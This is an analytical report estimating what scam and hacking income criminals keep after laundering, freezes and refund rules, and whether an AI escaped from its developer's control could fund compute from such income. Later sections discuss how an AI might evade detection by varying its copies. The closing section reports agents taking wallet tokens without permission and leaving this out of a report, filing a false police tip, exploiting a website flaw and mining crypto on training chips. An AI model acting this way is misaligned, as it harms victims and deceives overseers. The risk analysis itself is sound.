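An average also doesn't show how unevenly the losses fall. The typical criminal may lose nothing in a year, while another loses everything. In April 2026 Tether froze $344 million at two addresses, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). That was about 15 per cent of the amount it froze in the 12 months to mid-2026.

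Exchanges can freeze accounts too, but no one seems to have published a total for how much criminals lose this way. Faux mentions a romance-baiting case in which Binance, the most popular exchange for cashing out in Griffin and Mei's study, helped the authorities seize $112 million. ForkLog reports a seizure of nearly $61 million in North Carolina. Together, the two seizures equal 0.6 per cent of the $27.8 billion that entered suspicious accounts in an average year.

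Exchanges could probably stop much more. The 100 largest deposit addresses that Griffin and Mei found received $19.6 billion, about a fifth of the total, so closer checks on a small number of customers could have affected a large share of the money. Chainalysis thinks the risk of freezes may be one reason romance-baiting scammers now use exchanges less.

Holding bitcoin privately avoids both kinds of freeze but not every seizure, as the Prince Group case showed.

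### Theft by launderers, and who pays for frozen money

Launderers can also steal the money they handle. Chen met a broker in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, who had kept a scam company's money instead of passing it on. The company's owner offered a reward for finding the broker.

Guarantee marketplaces limit such theft by holding deposits from launderers. A launderer who is holding more money than their deposit has to settle before handling any more. A single payment larger than the deposit can still make theft worthwhile.

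Account freezes cause more disputes than theft does. One of Chen's interviewees called them a "friction cost". The parties agree in advance who will bear the loss if a bank freezes an account, then argue over whose fault the freeze was. If a victim realises too soon that the investment is fake and calls the police, the broker may blame the scam company for failing to keep up the pretence.

Some launderers take on this risk themselves. PYMNTS's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks Flagged as ‘Severe Threat’ by FinCEN* quotes a US Treasury advisory that attributes the networks' success partly to their willingness to absorb clients' losses. The amount a scammer keeps therefore depends on who bears the losses as well as on the fee. If banks freeze 10 per cent of the money and the launderer charges 15 per cent, the scammer keeps $85 of every $100 when the launderer bears the loss, but $76.50 when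 the scammer does.

### What remains of $100 million

The table follows $100 million in stolen money along two routes. On the low-cost route, victims send cryptocurrency themselves, as in many romance-baiting scams. On the high-cost route, they send bank transfers to mules' accounts, and the scammer bears the losses from freezes. Each percentage applies to the amount left after the row above.

| Deduction | Low-cost route | High-cost route | Basis for the rates |
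|---|---|---|---|
| Banks freeze mules' accounts | None | 10% ($10.0 million) | Assumed |
| Launderers turn bank money into USDT | None | 15% ($13.5 million) | NZ Herald |
| Launderers steal some of the money | None | 2% ($1.5 million) | Assumed |
| Transaction costs | 0.33% ($0.3 million) | 0.33% ($0.2 million) | Griffin and Mei |
| Stablecoin issuers and exchanges freeze money | 2.7% ($2.7 million) | 5% ($3.7 million) | Low: EMM Legal's total divided by Chainalysis's; high: assumed |
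| Buyers pay less for stolen cryptocurrency | 10% ($9.7 million) | 20% ($14.2 million) | Chainalysis, in Asia Times |
| **Money left to spend** | **$87.3 million** | **$56.8 million** | |

The laundering discount (fees and price cuts) takes about 10 per cent of the money on the low-cost route and 28 per cent on the high-cost one. Freezes and theft account for the rest of the losses.

The high-cost route is pessimistic, because a scammer who has already paid a launderer 15 per cent might be able to sell the resulting USDT for more than 80 per cent of its value. But laundering can cost even more in China. A fee of 60 per cent instead of 15 per cent would leave about $27 million.

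The transaction costs that Griffin and Mei measured are the smallest deduction on both routes. If they fell to zero, the scammer would gain less than $300,000 on the low-cost route. Halving the discount on stolen cryptocurrency would add almost $5 million.

Neither route includes money that banks recall before launderers receive it, or the cost of running the scam.

### Renting servers instead of buying houses

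Criminals who want to enjoy their wealth usually have to convert it. Amerhauser and Thill report that much of the money ends up in property, luxury goods, precious metals and bank accounts. A buyer who needed only digital services could skip the last deduction in the table if sellers accepted cryptocurrency at its full value. That would leave $97.0 million on the low-cost route instead of $87.3 million, and $71.0 million on the high-cost route instead of $56.8 million.

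Scam companies already save money this way when they buy from guarantee marketplaces, and some pay their workers through financial apps. The chief executive of one such app, Fincy, claimed that 90 per cent of employers in Shwe Kokko, Myanmar, had used it to pay staff. Fincy withdrew from the area in 2020 after allegations of money laundering.

Outside such places, fewer sellers accept cryptocurrency. Griffin and Mei note that people rarely use it to buy goods and services directly. Some companies accept it as payment for renting servers, but large cloud providers generally want a payment card or a bank account, and big customers usually have to sign a contract.

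A seller who accepts stolen USDT also risks having it frozen by Tether or an exchange. A seller who knows this will refuse the payment or charge more. If stolen cryptocurrency sells at a 10 per cent discount, a buyer gains from paying directly only when the seller's prices are less than about 11 per cent above normal. If the seller charged 15 per cent extra, the $97.0 million would buy only as much as $84.3 million at normal prices, less than the buyer could get by converting the money first. The saving therefore depends on finding sellers who do not check where a payment comes from.

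Spending money as it comes in would also reduce losses from freezes. Suppose money in a wallet has a 0.1 per cent chance each week of being frozen. Someone who spends it after a week loses 0.1 per cent on average, while someone who saves for a year to buy a house loses about 5 per cent. The house can still be seized years later, because it cannot be moved and a public register may show who owns it. Computing time cannot be seized once the buyer has used it, but the provider can close the account at any moment.

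So a buyer of digital services would probably face a smaller discount than a buyer of houses, at least for modest purchases. Building a data centre would be more like buying a house, because it requires land, large orders of chips and an electricity supply, and the sellers would want to know who was paying.

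## Making banks, platforms and telephone companies bear the losses

A scam usually passes through companies that could have stopped it. A platform shows the advert, a telephone company delivers the text message, one bank sends the payment and another receives it. If the victim bears the whole loss, these companies gain little by preventing it, and a platform that rejects a scam advert loses the fee. Some governments have therefore begun to make these companies pay for victims' losses.

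Suppose a new check costs a bank £2 million a year and stops £5 million in scams. If customers bear the losses, the bank is £2 million worse off for installing it. If the bank has to refund half the losses, the check saves it £2.5 million in refunds, for a net gain of £500,000. A check that cost the same but stopped only £3 million in scams would still save more than it cost, but the bank would save only £1.5 million in refunds, so it would not buy the check. When losses are split among several companies, more of them have a reason to prevent scams, but each saves less by doing so.

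Because refunds take nothing from criminals, the rules limit criminal income only if companies respond by stopping more payments.

| | Britain | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | March 2027 for most duties | December 2024 |
| Main frauds covered | Payments that consumers make to British accounts | Scams that use banks, telephone companies or platforms | Phishing through fake websites |
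| Who pays | The sending and receiving banks, half each | Companies that failed in their duties | The bank if it failed in its duties, otherwise the telephone company if it did, otherwise the victim |
| Losses before | £460 million in 2023 | A$2.0 billion in 2024 | S$1.1 billion in 2024 |
| Losses after | £576 million in 2025 | None yet | S$456 million in the first half of 2025 |

The losses cover more kinds of fraud than the rules do, so they do not show by themselves whether a rule worked.

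### Britain's mandatory refunds

The British rule applies to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that Britain was still the only country to require refunds for it. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money must reimburse it for half. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse a customer who did not take enough care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

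Many of the largest scams fall outside the rule. It excludes payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which are the usual route in romance-baiting. Victims also have to claim within 13 months. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, cites evidence that victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams. That evidence comes from a company that represents victims, and its cases may be unusually slow. But if the figure is even roughly right, banks can avoid reimbursing many of the scams with the largest losses.

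PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the money in eligible claims over the rule's first 18 months. Refunds rose from 54 to 65 per cent of all the APP losses that Frontier Economics measured. Victims' banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of eligible claims, so most of the refunded money was still a gain for criminals.

### Did the British rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that monthly losses were 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than between April and December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. It counted scams by the date of the payment, adjusted for a summer peak, and included only those reported within six months, so that older and recent scams had the same time to be reported.

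The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, seems to show the opposite. Its figures also cover business accounts and foreign payments, and they count a scam in the year the bank closed the case.

| Year | All APP losses | Investment scams | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £583 million | £172 million | £412 million |
| 2022 | £485 million | £114 million | £371 million |
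| 2023 | £460 million | £108 million | £352 million |
| 2024 | £484 million | £158 million | £326 million |
| 2025 | £576 million | £222 million | £355 million |

Frontier Economics attributes the difference mainly to investment scams, since many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. But losses from other scams were about the same in 2025 as in 2023. Rising losses on payments abroad probably offset some of the domestic fall. Consumers lost £21 million on these payments in 2023 and £60 million in 2025. If none of that £39 million increase came from investment scams, domestic losses from other scams fell by about £36 million, half of Frontier Economics' estimate.

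The rule may not have caused all of the fall. APP losses had already dropped by 21 per cent between 2021 and 2023, when most large banks followed a voluntary refund code. In the month the rule began, banks also gained the power to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer.

The best evidence that the rule worked is the difference between banks. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23 per cent. Unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, but probably not by this much in all of the first five. Receiving banks had paid almost nothing before, so the rule changed their incentives most. One firm told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

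Frontier Economics says it can't say definitively how large the rule's effect was. The regulator, the PSR, was less careful and announced that a fall of nearly 35,000 scams was "due to the policy".

Some of the fraud probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. If the rule caused all of the increase in payments abroad, that increase would offset more than half of the £73 million. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but they had been growing steadily since before the rule. Frontier Economics estimates that the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million, after allowing for payments abroad, scams that are slow to be reported and the banks' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million a year.

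APP losses then rose to £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Slow reporting can explain part of the £126 million lost to investment scams, but it is a poor explanation for purchase scams, because buyers soon notice that their goods have not arrived. Purchase scams cost £66 million in those six months, compared with £118 million in the whole of 2025.

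The British rule probably reduced domestic transfer scams by 10 to 20 per cent in its first year, but there is no sign that it reduced criminals' total income from British victims. If it also reduced investment scams, reported losses from those scams should start falling by about 2027.

### Australia's duties for three industries

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers platforms and telephone companies as well as banks. Parliament passed it in February 2025, and the government named the companies it applies to in May 2026. These companies must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. According to Gilbert + Tobin (2026), an Australian law firm, they face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, and victims can sue them for damages.

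Most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027, so there is no data yet on losses under them. Reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, before the law passed. Any later estimate of the framework's effect would have to account for that decline.

In Australia, a victim will generally have to show that a company failed in its duties, which is harder than claiming a refund in Britain. The Australian government has proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). This would help many victims but cover little of the money lost to investment scams.

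One complaints body will handle disputes with all three industries, but Galvin, Kiley and Nehme (2026) expect victims to simply ask their bank for the money, without helping it identify the platform or telephone company involved. The bank would then pay for other companies' failures, much as banks do in Britain. The framework also leaves out dating apps and online marketplaces, according to GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, although romance scams often begin on dating apps.

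### Singapore's order of responsibility

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It covers phishing scams in which a victim enters bank details on a fake website and the criminal takes the money. Banks must send immediate payment alerts, let customers freeze their own accounts and impose a 12-hour wait after someone sets up a new security token. Telephone companies must block texts from unauthorised senders and filter out malicious links. The bank bears the loss if it failed in its duties, the telephone company bears it if only the telephone company failed, and the victim bears it if neither did.

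The framework gives companies a strong reason to carry out the listed duties but little reason to do more. A bank that meets every duty owes nothing under it, however many customers lose money. In Britain, a bank with excellent controls still has to refund an eligible victim, so it gains from any further improvement.

Singapore's scam losses in the first half of 2025 were about 13 per cent lower than a year earlier. In more than 80 per cent of the cases reported in 2024, victims had made the transfers themselves. The Shared Responsibility Framework generally doesn't cover such cases, which include investment and romance scams, so it can explain little of the fall in losses.

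### What platforms earn from scam adverts

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to Martin's summary, the company projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $16 billion. Meta told Reuters that the estimate was too broad and included many legitimate adverts. It also says that scams undermine the trust its advertising business depends on.

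The $16 billion is what advertisers paid Meta, so the scammers' share of it is an operating cost, not what they earned. Some of it came from sellers of banned goods rather than fraudsters. A platform that earns money this way has a direct financial reason to tolerate some fraud.

Reuters also reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Suppose an advertiser pays a platform $1,000 and would cost victims $10,000 if it were fraudulent. A platform that had to cover those losses would refuse any advertiser with more than a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent. It would also turn away many honest businesses, which is a drawback of strict liability.

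Governments have mostly responded with proposals and lawsuits. In November 2025, two US senators asked federal agencies to investigate Meta, and the US Virgin Islands sued the company the next month. The SCAM Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to verify advertisers. European Union negotiators went further in November 2025, agreeing that platforms should repay banks that refund defrauded customers if the platforms knew about the fraudulent post and left it up.

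Meta aims to get 90 per cent of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent in October. It says the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. But the disputed projection was also for a tenth of revenue, so meeting the target would not guarantee a large fall in scam advertising.

### Why account removals do not measure losses

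In October 2026, alongside police raids in West Africa, American officials announced that technology companies had removed more than 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups linked to scam centres there. Meta gave the same figure for its own platforms. *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) lists 13 other companies that took part, so either they removed very few accounts or the official total counts only Meta's removals.

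The number of accounts removed does not show how much fraud the removals prevented. Many of the accounts may never have reached a victim, or may have been removed after the fraud was over. The effect also depends on what replacements cost. Replacing 3.7 million accounts would cost $370,000 at 10 cents each and $259 million at $70, the low end of what scam companies pay for one profile's identity documents. The lower cost would hardly matter to the gangs, but the higher one could put many out of business. Officials identified 89 victims with losses of $8.3 million, or about $2 per removed account.

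A better measure is how much fraud starts on platforms. In UK Finance's data, the online share of APP cases fell from 78 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2025, but total cases rose, so the number that started online stayed at roughly 160,000 a year. These figures come from a subset of cases, and banks could not identify the origin of 11 per cent of them in 2025.

Blocking text messages has a similar limit. *Finally! Text Scammers Just Lost Their Biggest Weapon in Australia* (Darko, 2026) describes Australian rules that, since 1 July 2026, have required organisations to register any name they send texts under. Phones mark unregistered names as unverified. This makes it harder to pose as a bank in a text, but it doesn't stop a stranger from writing from an ordinary number or moving the conversation to a messaging app. Singapore has required registration since 2023, but its total scam losses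 rose in 2024.

### Careless customers, delayed payments and easier targets

Some critics expect customers to take less care if banks will refund them. There is little sign of this in Britain. Banks there rejected about 3 per cent of claims for lack of care, though this is a weak measure of carelessness because banks told Frontier Economics that the standard is hard to apply. A January 2025 survey provides better evidence. Only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule, and the rest could not have been relying on it. This could change as more people learn about it.

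Refunds also tempt people to invent scams. Banks confirmed this in only 0.5 per cent of claims by value, but some suspect more cases than they can prove.

Delaying payments to catch fraud can burden many honest customers. After the rule began, about £116 of every £1 million sent through Britain's main instant payment system went to APP scams. Suppose a bank delays 1 per cent of the money and catches half of the fraud. Of every £10,000 it delays, £58 is fraudulent, so more than 99 per cent of the delayed money is honest. Frontier Economics found more friction for some customers but no clear fall in use of the system. A delay of a few hours may matter little to most people, but it can be a serious problem for someone completing a house purchase.

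Fraudsters may also turn to people in less protected countries. Nobody has measured whether Britain's rule had this effect, but scammers appear to have moved from Chinese to Western victims when laundering in China became expensive. If a gang contacts Canadians instead of Britons, the losses just move to Canada. Similar rules in many countries would leave fewer easy targets.

### Would these controls bind an automated scammer?

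A fall in income would hurt a human gang more than an AI with lower costs. Suppose both take in £100, and the gang spends £85 to earn it while the AI spends £20. If better bank controls cut takings by 21 per cent, the gang makes a loss of £6 and may give up, but the AI still makes a profit of £59.

Payment delays would probably hinder an AI and a criminal gang about equally. They remove an AI's advantage in moving money quickly. But British bank staff often have to talk a customer out of a payment, and an AI could cheaply keep in touch with thousands of victims during the delay, reassuring each one that the payment was genuine. A gang would need many workers to do the same.

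Identity checks could restrict an AI more than a gang. Both would need stolen documents or human accomplices to open bank accounts or pass as verified advertisers, but gangs already have recruiters and contacts. Making receiving banks pay for fraud losses gives them a reason to look for such accounts, which they can do without knowing whether a person or a program controls them.

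## What the cases imply for an AI, and where the comparison fails

The cases differ in how much money they bring in, what limits it and how much of it the criminals keep.

| Case | Income | Main limit | Effect of automation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam compounds and romance-baiting | Just under $40 billion a year | Skilled staff for one gang, victims for the whole industry | Cheaper early conversations | 57% to 87%, before running costs |
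| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion reported in 2025 | Organisations able to pay, accounts to receive the money | More plausible requests, but no larger payments | 42% to 78%, before laundering |
| Ransomware | $820 million in 2025 | Victims' refusal to pay | More attacks for about the same income | About 80% for an affiliate, before laundering |
| Crypto token fraud | $151 million in six months on three exchanges | Buyers' attention | Programs already do most of the work | Not measured; rival bots take some |
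| Guarantee marketplaces | About $130 million a year for Xinbi, if its fee was 1% | Access to a messaging app and a stablecoin | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chinese-language laundering networks | About $2.4 billion in fees in 2025 | People willing to lend bank accounts | Small, because transfers already take minutes | Much of it goes to money mules |

Software can run a crypto token fraud almost alone, but romance-baiting brings in over 100 times as much and still relies on people to extract and launder the money. An AI would have to replace or hire those people to earn the larger income.

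The argument's first premise, that criminals take very large sums through remote work, holds even at the low estimate of $70 billion a year. The other three premises depend on how an AI would differ from a gang.

### What an AI could do better than a gang

The second premise is that an AI could do the work. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested this by having AI agents run romance scams in a simulated online environment. Very small models could not manage a scam on their own, and the safeguards of the most advanced models held. But medium-sized open models could run the scams, and cut the cost by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. Trafficked workers are therefore probably no longer cheaper than AI, although insiders said they were in 2024 and 2025.

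The test measured costs, so it does not show how much real victims would pay. The saving is also modest compared with a scam company's revenue, because early-stage workers cost only a fairly small part of it.

A more capable AI could leave routine conversations to a cheap open model and do only the difficult parts.

Speaking every language may be worth more to an AI than paying no wages, because it increases the number of people the AI can reach. Scam companies advertise for speakers of Polish and Swedish, which suggests that they don't have enough people who speak those languages. But translation software has already reduced this advantage.

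An AI also has no body to arrest and no premises to raid. It could cut its costs quickly if its income fell, whereas a scam company has to pay its guards and landlord even in a bad month. Rohlf notes that an agent would know exactly how long its resources would last and could run a less accurate version of itself to make them last longer.

### What a gang has and an AI lacks

The third premise is that an AI could keep and spend its earnings. Gangs rely partly on officials and force to protect their money, and an AI would have neither.

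An operation without buildings has less need for officials to protect it, but an AI still depends on the companies that rent it servers and hold its accounts. Any of them can close an account without a court order. Chen Zhi's alleged protectors kept the police away for years, but an anonymous customer has nobody at a hosting company to keep its account open.

An AI cheated by its criminal partners would be in much the same position as the affiliate who attacked Change Healthcare. When ALPHV's developers apparently kept his share of the ransom, about $17.6 million, he could only complain on a forum and hold on to the stolen data. A scam company in Cambodia could at least offer a reward for finding the broker who robbed it.

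An AI could limit such losses by using launderers who have posted deposits with a guarantee marketplace. But if each deposit were $200,000, about the largest known at Xinbi, an AI that never trusted a launderer with more than their deposit would need about 90 transactions to launder $18 million.

An AI's dependence on computers is more serious. A gang that loses access to ChatGPT can switch to another model or go back to writing its own messages. An AI that runs through its developer's service stops when the developer cuts it off. One that has copied itself elsewhere stops if it loses all the powerful chips it runs on.

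Copies of one model may also share habits, so that catching one helps investigators find the others. Suppose 1,000 independent gangs each have a 5 per cent chance of being caught in any month. After a year, about 540 are still operating. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an AI are so alike that catching one exposes them all, and the group's monthly risk is also 5 per cent. There is then a 54 per cent chance that all of them survive the year and a 46 per cent chance that none do, although the average number of survivors is the same as for the gangs.

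Some evidence suggests that AI-written fraud is recognisable. In the 2024 phishing trial, a model acting as a detector caught all 301 AI-written emails. To avoid detection, an AI could vary its copies' behaviour or give them different underlying models, but it would have to guess which habits investigators were looking for. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement or modelling an adversary, though newer models may have improved.

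### Why a large entrant earns less than the average

The fourth premise is that an AI could expand without meeting new limits. Suppose that scam centres take $40 billion a year, that a new AI puts in *e* times as much effort as all of them together, and that everyone earns in proportion to effort. The AI's income is then

AI's income = total takings × e ÷ (1 + e)

The result depends on how much the total grows when more scammers compete for victims. The table compares two invented possibilities with simply multiplying the old average.

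| AI's effort compared with the industry's | Income at the old average | Income if the total stays at $40 billion | Income if the total grows with the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 million | $396 million | $398 million |
| Equal | $40 billion | $20 billion | $28 billion |
| 10 times | $400 billion | $36 billion | $121 billion |

The average is a good guide to what a small entrant would earn, though if the total is fixed, nearly all of that income comes at the expense of other scammers. For a large entrant, the average is badly misleading. If the total is fixed, an AI that goes from matching the industry's effort to ten times that effort earns an extra $16 billion. That is about $1.8 billion for each increment of effort that would have earned $40 billion at the old average.

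One owner could coordinate all of an AI's copies, so they wouldn't have to compete with each other. In Herley and Florêncio's model of phishing, a single owner of the pool of money that can be stolen stops adding effort at or before the point where takings peak. Coordination would therefore make an AI's fraud more profitable by limiting how many copies worked on it.

More fraud also provokes a stronger response. Suppose governments and banks react to a surge in scams with controls that cut every scammer's takings by 20 per cent. A scam company that takes in $30 million loses $6 million, but it did little to cause the surge and would gain almost nothing by holding back. An AI that takes in half of a $40 billion industry's revenue loses $4 billion because of its own growth. China's campaign against the sale of bank accounts helped push laundering fees as high as 60 per cent, which suggests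 that a determined response can cost criminals much more than 20 per cent of their takings.

Defenders can use AI too. GovAI thinks AI could reduce cybercrime overall, though it says nobody has the data to confirm this.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below apply the income formula to one year. The first is an AI that takes 1 per cent of the BEC losses reported to the FBI. The second is an AI that takes 1 per cent of UNODC's lower estimate for East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. The third is an AI that matches North Korea's hackers, the largest known single actor. The figures for the third scenario come from TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, which covers 2026 up to 30 October.

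| Term | 1% of reported BEC losses | 1% of UNODC's lower estimate | North Korea's thefts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or organisations approached | 248,000 (assumed) | 441.5 million (assumed) | Does not apply |
| Share who pay | 0.1% (assumed) | 0.01% (assumed) | Does not apply |
| Average payment | $123,000 (FBI) | $20,000 (assumed) | Does not apply |
| **Gross revenue** | **$30.5 million** | **$883 million** | **$7.4 billion** |
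| Recalled, frozen or seized | 40% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | 36% (TRM Labs) |
| Laundering fee | 15% (NZ Herald) | 25% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |
| Operating costs, at 10% of gross revenue | $3 million (assumed) | $88 million (assumed) | $740 million (assumed) |
| **Usable income** | **$12.5 million** | **$508 million** | **$3.0 billion** |

In the BEC scenario, how much the AI keeps depends most on the share of the money that is recalled. If 22 per cent is recalled, the AI keeps about $17 million, and if 58 per cent is recalled, it keeps about $8 million. The gross revenue is about what a scam company with 300 workers takes in, so an AI would not have to be exceptional among criminals to earn it.

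The Asian scenario equals about 29 such companies, and the AI would have to contact nearly a fifth of the roughly 2.4 billion people in the region UNODC's estimate covers. Assuming that 1 person in 10,000 pays is generous. If Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the worker who targeted 50,000 people a month, brought in the usual $100,000 a year in payments of $20,000, only about 1 in 120,000 of his targets paid. If 1 in 100,000 paid, the AI would need 4.4 billion approaches to find the same number of payers, which is more than the region's population. Its usable income would then fall from $508 million to about $110 million, assuming accounts cost 10 cents per approach and other costs stayed the same.

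The laundering fee also matters a lot here, because China is among the places that reported the largest losses. A 60 per cent fee on all the money would leave about $230 million.

Fraud on this scale would be hard to notice in global cybercrime totals, because the $883 million is less than 0.2 per cent of what GovAI estimates cybercrime costs the world each year. GovAI suggests watching for other signs, such as changes in the labour market for fraud, which might show that software was replacing workers.

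### North Korea as a benchmark

Most of the $7.4 billion comes from one theft in late October 2026, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The previous record was the February 2025 theft from another exchange, Bybit. Fortune (2025) puts that loss at $1.4 billion, or about 40 per cent of all cryptocurrency stolen that year.

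A typical year brings in much less. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* reports Chainalysis's estimate of just over $2 billion for 2025, then a record. If 10 per cent of that were frozen and the other assumptions stayed the same, usable income would be about $1.2 billion. TRM's figures imply an average of about $600 million a year from 2017 to 2025, before freezes and laundering.

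The thefts also vary widely in size. TRM counts 100 since 2017, and five of them account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. The other 95 averaged about $39 million each. An AI that tried to copy North Korea should therefore expect long periods of modest takings, unless it was much better at breaking into exchanges.

State-backed theft differs from fraud in ways that make it a poor guide to what an AI could earn from scams. A hacker who gets into an exchange's wallets takes billions of dollars without persuading thousands of people to pay, so the number of potential victims hardly matters. North Korea shelters its hackers from arrest and can wait years to spend the money. It also places IT workers in foreign companies, and The Record describes these workers and the thefts as a way to replace income North Korea lost when it was cut off from the global financial system. A government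 can spend the money on its officials, trading companies and army, whereas an AI would have to find sellers willing to deal with it.

A smaller North Korean scheme, called FaceStealer, is closer to fraud. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that it used hijacked messaging apps and deepfake videos to steal $400 million in 18 months. Even with a state behind it, the scheme took about $270 million a year, less than a twentieth of the Binance theft.

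The Binance case also shows how much attention a huge theft attracts. Stablecoin issuers and a body that can intervene in one of the blockchain networks froze nearly $2.7 billion. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes a Justice Department official who described this as "about half" of the loss, though it was closer to 43 per cent. By 12 November the department had court approval to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen money.

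TRM found that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they spent days moving and swapping the money in thousands of seemingly automated transactions. Since the hackers already seem to automate this work, an AI would gain little from speed alone. The FBI published a list of the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and asked exchanges to block them, so even assets that no issuer can freeze may be hard to sell.

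Hacking is still the easiest way a very capable AI could earn far more than a gang. A shortage of people willing to pay limits scams, but it wouldn't limit hacking. But few organisations hold billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and each large theft gives the rest a reason to improve their security.

### Compared with what technology companies spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Much of it went on data centres. The last column below assumes that renting one advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour.

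| Scenario | Usable income | Share of the four companies' spending | Time they took to spend as much | Chips it could rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of reported BEC losses | $12.5 million | 0.003% | 16 minutes | About 480 |
| 1% of UNODC's lower estimate | $508 million | 0.12% | 11 hours | About 19,000 |
| North Korea's thefts in 2026 | $3.0 billion | 0.7% | Less than 3 days | About 115,000 |

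None of these incomes would let an AI compete with the large companies in building data centres. Even all the money scam centres take in a year, before deductions, is less than a tenth of what the four companies spent.

An AI would need much less money just to keep itself running. If a very large model takes 100 chips to run, the income in the BEC scenario would pay for four copies all year, each able to hold many conversations at once. So criminal income could plausibly support an AI that had escaped its developer's control, but paying to train a more capable successor would be much harder.

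### Is it harder to earn the money or to spend it?

Writers on AI risk disagree about this. Some think online crime is hard to stop, but governments could fairly easily stop a criminal AI from buying computing power. An AI would need many chips to grow, and the more copies it ran, the more likely someone would be to notice them. If governments were alarmed enough to slow down AI development, they could also restrict sales to unknown customers.

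Others point out that suitable chips are spread around the world, in gaming computers as well as data centres, and that some companies rent them out with hardly any identity checks. An AI could pay people to deal with sellers on its behalf, and some countries would probably have lax rules. If it ran as dozens of separate groups, it would be difficult to shut them all down. People who hold this view generally don't expect such an AI to get as much computing power as a rich company.

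Whether earning or spending the money is harder probably depends on the amount. The 480 chips in the BEC scenario would fit in 60 ordinary servers, which an AI could rent from several companies. Earning the $12.5 million looks harder, because it requires accounts, launderers and about 248 successful frauds. In the North Korean scenario, spending is probably harder, because few sellers could supply 115,000 chips, and they would want to know who was paying.

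Rohlf raises the possibility that an AI could take over other people's computers instead of paying for computing power. In the early days of the internet, self-copying programs called worms spread to more than a tenth of all connected machines within hours. But large language models need powerful graphics chips that most machines lack, and defenders have become much better at stopping worms. The AI could also lose the stolen computing power as soon as the owner noticed.

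### Has an AI committed fraud on its own?

There seems to be no documented case of an AI system defrauding people of money without a human directing it. The known incidents involve agents that took resources or deceived someone, usually while trying to finish a task.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the closest case. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model had to get a trading app running on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. This required tokens to pay fees, but the model had no permission to spend any. After failing to get free tokens, it checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough tokens and used them. The model's logs show that it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending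 out of its final report.

This resembles theft more than fraud, since the model deceived nobody to get the tokens. They were worth almost nothing, and the model took them for its assigned task rather than to build up savings. But it took something it knew might not be its to use, and did not mention this in its report.

Anthropic disclosed other incidents in October. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company's agents sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. The first involved deception and the second saved money, but neither tricked a person into handing over money.

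The Alibaba-affiliated team's agent came closer to earning an income when it mined cryptocurrency. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, it used graphics processors set aside for its own training, so it did not need a victim who would believe it.

Other cases may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI had logs of the wallet incident but discovered the incident only in an audit 91 days later. If an AI committed fraud from rented servers, its developer would have no such logs, and the victims would probably assume the scammer was a person.
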